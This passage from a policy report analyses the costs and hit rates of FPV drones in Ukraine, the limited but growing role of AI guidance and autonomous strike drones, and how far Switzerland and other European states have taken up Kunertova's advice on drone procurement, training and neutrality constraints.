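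The calculation also counts only the price of the drone. One FPV strike takes three to six people, according to Bondar and Mande, and at a 30% hit rate they have to launch more than three times for each hit. If crew time and other costs come to more than about $360 per launch, a $2,500 drone that never misses becomes the cheaper choice. If the $2,500 drone hits 90% of the time, those costs have to exceed $500 per launch. Every extra flight also gives the enemy another chance to find the crew, because a drone's radio signals, which Kunertova calls the new cigarette in the trenches, can reveal its unit's position.

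Missed chances are harder to value. Three cheap drones that each have a 30% chance of hitting give a 66% chance of at least one hit if their failures are independent. Under jamming they often aren't, because whatever stopped the first drone may also stop the next two. A truck may also be gone before the second drone arrives. It therefore makes sense to keep some protected drones for targets that offer only one chance and use cheap ones where the crew can try again.

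Better support can be worth more than better equipment. CEPA reports that the effectiveness of FPV missions in one group of Ukrainian units rose from around 30% to 70% after workshops near the front began adjusting the drones as Russian jamming changed. At 70%, a $500 drone costs about $714 per hit, excluding the workshop.

### Where AI has found a role

Kunertova wrote in the King's College paper that AI on the battlefield "is still searching for its definitive role". She saw promise in drones that navigate without a radio link, recognise targets or let one person direct several aircraft. But she thought AI had so far been much more useful at headquarters, where it sorts data and supports decisions.

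Kunertova doubted military AI partly because war is unstable and its data offer few reliable patterns to learn from, and because AI systems find patterns without understanding the situation. Tiny changes to a picture can alter how a system classifies it, so an enemy can try to cause errors. She also expected soldiers to distrust autonomous weapons.

The paper appeared in April 2025, but its latest sources date from September 2024, and the description was fair for that period. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. CSIS confirms the value of AI behind the front, where it has replaced 99% of the human labour needed to extract intelligence from sound and text.

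The same CSIS study is much more positive about the drones themselves. With autonomous navigation, which can finish an attack after the link to the pilot fails, success rates rose to around 70 to 80 per cent, and one or two drones could replace eight or nine. CSIS concludes that a strike becomes three to four times more likely to succeed. On that basis, an AI-guided version of a $500 drone could cost $1,500 to $2,000 without raising the cost per hit. The estimate of success is uncertain because it comes from interviews with people who make or use the systems, and "success" could mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target.

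Bondar, who wrote the study, told Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine probably wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought that year. Ukraine had published no such target. If half of a fleet began hitting four times as often, the whole fleet would score two and a half times as many hits.

The 2025 study also weakens Kunertova's objection about data. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets for narrow tasks, such as recognising a vehicle, and retrain them often. Her objection still applies to tasks that need judgement, such as working out why a vehicle is there. On deception, CSIS reports that the software can recognise decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but only if developers keep giving it new data from the front. AI guidance therefore needs the same quick updates that Western ministries find difficult.

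By 2026 AI had an established but limited role. Bondar and Mande describe target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, adds that the technology cannot yet fully replace the operator. According to the 2025 study, swarms, in which drones make decisions together, were still limited to small experiments, which supports Kunertova's scepticism about them.

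Russia's V2U drone is the main challenge to her account. In April 2026 CSIS concluded that Russia had probably used the V2U in combat as a fully autonomous drone. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but did find enough computing power to run AI software. The drones also appeared to choose targets by themselves. Bondar and Mande are more guarded in their later paper, writing that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish and that Russia has come closest. The evidence that the V2U flies without an operator is strong, but it does not show that the drone chooses targets well. Russia has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

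### Skilled people

The 2024 report credits good drone performance largely to skilled specialists, and in the King's College paper Kunertova adds that drones reduce the need for personnel less than buyers hope. Armed forces still need people to fly and repair them, analyse their data, write their software, run their communications and guard everyone who does this work. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry, and people still steered the machines from a distance.

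Berthelsen and Hartmann offer the best support for this argument. Conscription put programmers and engineers into front-line units, where they could see problems and knew how to solve them. Ukraine then used scoreboards to identify the units that were best with drones and sent them more talent and new technology. An army that buys the same drones but has few such people would probably get worse results.

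Russia treats training as equally important. Private drone schools there update their courses as quickly as the equipment changes and pass pilots' feedback directly to engineers. CSIS calls training "a central engine of combat power" and reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030.

AI guidance seems to weaken Kunertova's claim, because it reduces the need for expert pilots. According to CSIS, a soldier can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas training used to require extensive flying time. But somebody still has to collect new data, retrain the models and decide when to trust them, so the scarce skills become those of technicians and commanders. Kunertova's claim still holds if it covers these skills, but an army that responded only by training more pilots would not fix the shortage.

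Kunertova recommends investing in new skills and changing how armed forces are organised, in steps small enough to last. The reorganisation may be harder. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training*, an article on NATO and EU forces, argues that drones shift authority to lower ranks, which challenges traditional hierarchies. Officers who learned to wait for orders from above will not necessarily let a sergeant change tactics or equipment.

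### Who decides to strike

In the King's College paper, Kunertova distinguishes three positions for the human operator. A person "in the loop" makes the decision for the machine, a person "on the loop" supervises its actions, and a person "out of the loop" only watches. Even an operator in the loop may have little control, since they may have just a few seconds to decide after the AI has identified a target. Operators can also have automation bias, by which she means trusting a machine despite its mistakes or becoming unreasonably suspicious of it.

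Ukraine's practice in 2025 was to leave the decision to attack with people, who could override the autonomous functions. But an operator can't call back a drone that resists jamming by working without a radio link. People then have to control the drone before launch, by limiting where it may fly, for how long and what it may attack. These limits depend on the drone's ability to recognise what it sees, and Kunertova's doubts about AI are most persuasive on this point.

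The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Bondar and Mande argue that this should include software that directs many drones by picking the targets and assigning the weapons, even if each drone is simple. Otherwise the rules would apply to each drone but not to the software that made the decision. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

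Kunertova recommends that armed forces define clear roles for autonomous systems, specify when a person must decide, supervise or only watch, and train operators to resist automation bias. Bondar and Mande are more impatient and want American forces to start experimenting in exercises now, arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every attack. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an army can hardly define a sensible role for a system it has never tried. Exercises let it find out how often the system picks the wrong target before using it in combat.

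## How far Switzerland and Europe took up the advice

Much of what Kunertova recommended has since become Swiss policy. The army is buying small drones, a federal task force is testing armed ones with start-ups and universities, and the first drone battalion is due in 2028. This doesn't show that anyone acted on her advice, because Swiss planners were watching the same war and could have drawn the same conclusions. Citations in official documents or records of officials consulting her would be better evidence, but there is little of it, and there is no confirmed case in which her work changed a policy.

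### Citations and press use

The clearest citations are in a July 2025 analysis by Capaul, a CSS researcher, in *stratos*, the journal of the Swiss Armed Forces. Capaul cites the 2024 report twice, for the early successes of the TB2 and the Switchblade 300 and for the TB2 as a typical drone of the war's first phase. Both citations support facts about the war rather than recommendations. Because CSS also published the report, they are weak evidence of its reach beyond the institute.

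Official texts contain less evidence that Kunertova's advice was taken up. *Taskforce Drohnen* (2025), a presentation by the federal procurement office armasuisse introducing its drone task force to industry, does not mention her. On 26 September 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, approved a report on buying military drones. The summary in SPARTANAT's *Drones for the military* (2025) names no outside researcher, but the full report might cite her.

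A defence industry site reprinted Kunertova's 2022 article on European armed forces. NATO sponsored her research, which shows that officials wanted it, but not that they followed its advice.

The 2024 report cannot have led to the creation of the Swiss task force, which began work on 14 June 2024, about two months before the report came out. Official interest goes back to at least January 2021, when a parliamentary committee was asking what drones meant for Swiss security. The Swiss government (Bundesrat) answered with *Die Sicherheit der Schweiz angesichts der Drohnentechnologie* on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Kunertova's earlier writings, including the 2022 chapter on Swiss options, could have reached the founders of the task force, but no evidence has emerged that they did.

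### Six drones, ten years late

In 2015 the Swiss government planned to buy six unarmed Hermes 900 reconnaissance drones from the Israeli company Elbit and complete the project in 2019. The CHF 298 million budget also covers ground equipment and two simulators. According to a 2024 audit by the Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK), *Prüfung der Einsatztauglichkeit der Aufklärungsdrohne*, the drones will not meet all military requirements before 2029.

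One cause is that, at the time of the audit, the Swiss company RUAG was still developing the system that should let the drone detect and avoid other aircraft. Without it, the drones cannot fly alone by day in uncontrolled airspace, so the army has to pay for an escort aircraft. armasuisse had meant to buy a working product and ended up running a development project. The auditors blamed excessive ambition, poor planning, weak risk management and underestimated complexity.

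The air force took over two unfinished drones in January 2023 to gain experience. A technical fault stopped the flying in March, and test pilots found serious defects about ten months after the handover. armasuisse rejected much of the audit and defended the early handover, arguing that it would otherwise have found the defects only at the end, at a higher cost. That is a reasonable argument for testing early, but armasuisse had also paid almost the whole price by then, and it conceded that this would make it difficult to change how it managed its suppliers.

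Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster, reported that Elbit had also missed two extended deadlines for an automatic landing system. The defence ministry considered cancelling the purchase, but Urs Loher, the head of armasuisse, expected Elbit to respond with counterclaims. By September 2025 the air force had three of the drones and, according to armasuisse's *Reconnaissance drone system 15 (ADS 15)* (2025), was due to have all six by the end of 2026.

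The problems came from adapting a few expensive aircraft to special requirements under a contract that was hard to change, so they are not evidence against large surveillance drones in general.

### From the task force to the drone battalion

The task force took a different approach, starting with small and medium-sized drones that Swiss firms could make. After a round table with industry on 9 July 2024, armasuisse (2024) announced that Switzerland planned to deploy "a large number of different types of drones". This plan is close to Kunertova's idea of drone diversity, and the announcement came a month before her report.

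Swissinfo put the budget at CHF 47 million over three years, less than a sixth of the cost of the reconnaissance drones. The money pays for prototypes and trials, and equipping the army later would require regular procurement projects. Thomas Rothacher, who leads the task force, wanted Switzerland to know by 2027 how to use armed drones over long distances "in extraordinary situations".

The defence ministry at first wanted drone development to be as self-sufficient as possible. It has since lowered this ambition, and armasuisse's *Mission and Role of the Taskforce Drones* calls complete independence "neither realistic nor desirable". One reason is that no Swiss drone company can make computer chips, as Swissinfo's *Evolving drone warfare sparks re-think in Swiss army* explains. Officials have therefore considered trading Swiss products for chips and stockpiling reprogrammable ones.

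The Federal Council's 2025 report answered a 2023 request from Josef Dittli, a member of the upper house. By then the army had been introducing very small drones for six years and had projects for loitering munitions and defence against small drones. The government acknowledged that its buying process was long for such a fast-changing technology. It hoped to ease the problem by buying in stages, but still preferred traditional purchases to other ways of financing drones.

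In March 2026 the government asked for about CHF 3.4 billion for the armed forces, with a focus on air defence, drone protection and cyber capabilities, Oetiker reported in *Federal Council requests around four billion francs for army expansion* (2026). The drone battalion followed on 19 June, according to the aero.de article *Schweizer Militär stellt eigene Drohneneinheit auf* (2026). In the government's new defence guidelines, the defence ministry (VBS) describes the battalion as the core for introducing uncrewed systems throughout the army.

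On 27 August the ministry announced a centre for uncrewed systems and a recruit school for drone specialists. The centre will combine a technology hub, where the army works with universities and companies, with a military command that tests the results under realistic conditions. Swissinfo's *Swiss army to create new drone centre* cites the growing number of drones flying over military sites and critical infrastructure in Switzerland as a reason for the investment.

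World Radio Switzerland's *Govt wants war drones and fighting robots* reported that these plans depend on extra funding, including from a proposed rise in value-added tax.

### How close the Swiss steps come to the advice

Switzerland has clearly moved toward the variety of drones Kunertova recommends. The projects in armasuisse's *Taskforce Drones* (2025) include attack drones, larger aircraft that carry them, drones that intercept other drones, and swarms. A Swiss tender for mini-drones in the EU's procurement database, TED (2025), gave bidders two points for each additional manufacturer whose drones they could supply, under a criterion weighted at 30%. Swissinfo reported a budget of CHF 108 million for mini-drones, accessories and services.

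Having several manufacturers helps if one of them fails to deliver. But ten makes of small camera drone would still do only one job, so they would not amount to drone diversity. Most of the Swiss armed types are still prototypes.

The ministry's plans for its buying cycle have changed more than its actual buying. In August 2026 it promised to buy "in smaller quantities and in shorter cycles", according to Unmanned Airspace's *Switzerland invests in C-UAS, plans drone battalion by 2028*. The promise reported there includes no target length for the cycles, so nobody can yet measure the ministry's progress.

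Rothacher thinks that stockpiling drones makes no sense because they become outdated too quickly, and that a network of agile companies should be able to make and modify them when a conflict comes. But Capaul reports that a Ukrainian FPV team uses 15 to 25 drones on an average day of fighting. Fifty such teams would need 750 to 1,250 a day, and a network that has only built prototypes could hardly supply that many in the first weeks of a war. Some stock seems unavoidable, even if part of it becomes outdated. Benedikt Roos, the army chief, hopes to reduce the shortfall by starting industrial production in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss army expects to start manufacturing military drones by 2027*.

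Capaul argues against waiting for mature technology because much of the value of drones comes from tactics, software and short chains of command, which an army can't buy ready-made and has to develop by trial and error. Capaul also sees an advantage for small, defensive states such as Switzerland, because drones are good at stopping an attacker from gaining ground. But even a defensive army has to counterattack at some point, so it needs ways to break up the enemy's network of drones.

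The Swiss trials fit this reasoning, although the task force had scheduled them before Capaul's article appeared. In August and September 2025, fifteen recruits from tank and infantry schools took a five-week course in flying FPV drones. They then helped develop procedures for attack drones in a field experiment, according to armasuisse's *Swiss Armed Forces continue to develop their skills* (2025). In December the task force tested Swiss attack and defence drones at a mountain firing range to see how mature they were.

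Fifteen pilots are a very small start, and the recruit school is more important. Switzerland has conscription, so programmers and engineers already pass through its army, as they do in Ukraine. However, the 2025 report found that the army lacked places for realistic practice with military drones and drone defences. The government was considering training grounds abroad and exercises limited in time and area to spare the population.

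Switzerland has also only partly taken up the advice to work with new companies. The task force welcomes start-ups and consortia, but it pays no subsidies and generally won't finance a new development unless the company already has relevant skills or facilities. Companies that take part in its trials have no claim to a later contract. These rules protect public money and fair competition, but they largely leave in place the "Valley of Death" between prototype and purchase, where a start-up may do well in the trials and still run out of money before the army orders anything.

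Drone defence equipment has advanced faster than the law. In November 2025, after a four-week test at Meiringen aerodrome, armasuisse chose the Swiss supplier Securiton to deliver several systems against mini-drones. According to armasuisse's *Defence against minidrones* (2025), the army could also use them to support civilian authorities. It is still unclear who should act when a drone appears over a power station in peacetime.

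The Social Democrats in parliament, who were also campaigning against the purchase of F-35 fighter jets, pressed this point in *Stopp der F-35 verhilft zu mehr Schutz des Luftraums* (SP-Bundeshausfraktion, 2025). They complained that the army, the cantonal police and the federal offices for communications and civil aviation had no clear division of responsibility below the threshold of war, and that the 2025 report dealt only with war. The second complaint is overstated, since the government did discuss how the army could defend itself against drones in everyday situations. But others soon shared the party's concern about civilian sites. *National Council wants to regulate the protection of Swiss airspace more clearly* (blue News, 2026) reported that the lower house had adopted a motion to settle responsibilities. In August 2026 a government working group was still reviewing them.

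### Neutrality and the Auterion case

Switzerland has more than a hundred robotics and drone start-ups, the kind of company Kunertova wants governments to work with, but its neutrality makes it hard for them to become military suppliers. Under the Hague Convention on neutrality, Switzerland must treat all parties to a conflict equally, so it bans weapons exports to countries at war. A Swiss company therefore cannot sell attack drones to Ukraine and then improve them for the Swiss army based on how they perform there.

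Swissinfo's *Switzerland's drone dilemma* describes Auterion, which Lorenz Meier co-founded in 2017 to market an open-source autopilot he had developed as a student at ETH Zurich. The company once had a policy against weapons, but soon after moving its headquarters from Zurich to Arlington, Virginia, in 2024, it announced a flight computer that helps drones reach their targets despite jamming. Meier said it had already worked in combat.

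Auterion still has a research office in Zurich and says its employees there work only on civilian business. Swiss export controls apply to anything the company develops in that office, wherever its headquarters are. But software is hard to control because a company can develop military uses for a civilian product in another country. ETH Zurich says it has no influence over the business decisions of private companies, even those that began at the university.

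Neutrality was probably not the only reason for the move. Romeo Durscher, who worked in Auterion's American management, recalled that the company had struggled to sell drones to fire brigades and police. Investors wanted a larger market, and the American military offered one. A looser export law might have kept the headquarters in Zurich, but it would not have given Auterion a customer as large as the Pentagon.

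Companies that stay in Switzerland have a small home market and restricted access to foreign ones. According to SPARTANAT, the government's 2025 report found that Swiss licensing of arms exports had become more restrictive by international standards since a change in the law in May 2022. It also found that no company in Switzerland was making drones that count as war material. Nathanael Apter of the Drone Industry Association noted that young companies in Germany and France were benefiting from Ukrainian orders, which neutrality rules prevent their Swiss competitors from taking.

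European states have also lost confidence in Switzerland and its arms industry, according to the Federal Council's overview of its armaments strategy (Conseil fédéral, 2025). This weakens the plan to rely on a network of Swiss manufacturers, because they need regular orders in peacetime to be available in a war.

Swiss politicians disagree about the remedy. Priska Seiler Graf, a Social Democrat, wanted stricter export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. These would make it harder for Swiss technology to reach a battlefield unintentionally, as U-Blox chips did in Russian Orlan-10 drones. They would also make the companies the army wants to work with even more dependent on the Swiss market.

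### The rest of Europe

Germany changed its mind about armed drones more visibly than Switzerland. Critics of the Social Democrats reminded the Bundestag that the party had doubted the importance of drones on the battlefield until a few years earlier. In a later answer to the Bundestag, the government called drones a key military capability and said that armies increasingly used small ones as weapons as well as for reconnaissance. Its defence ministry had set up a drone task force of its own. The two neighbours have different alliances and export laws but responded in much the same way, which suggests that the war was the main cause.

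NATO's support for new companies also began too early to be a response to Kunertova's reports. Its leaders agreed in 2021 to create DIANA, a programme that helps start-ups develop technology with both civilian and military uses. The programme matches her advice on new suppliers, but each member state still decides whether to buy from them.

The EU has concentrated on protection at home. Its action plan on drones calls for civilian and military authorities to prepare together, since an incident in one member state can affect the others. Member states remain mainly responsible for guarding borders, public spaces and critical infrastructure. Each government therefore still has to decide which of its authorities may stop a drone, a question Switzerland was also trying to settle in 2026.
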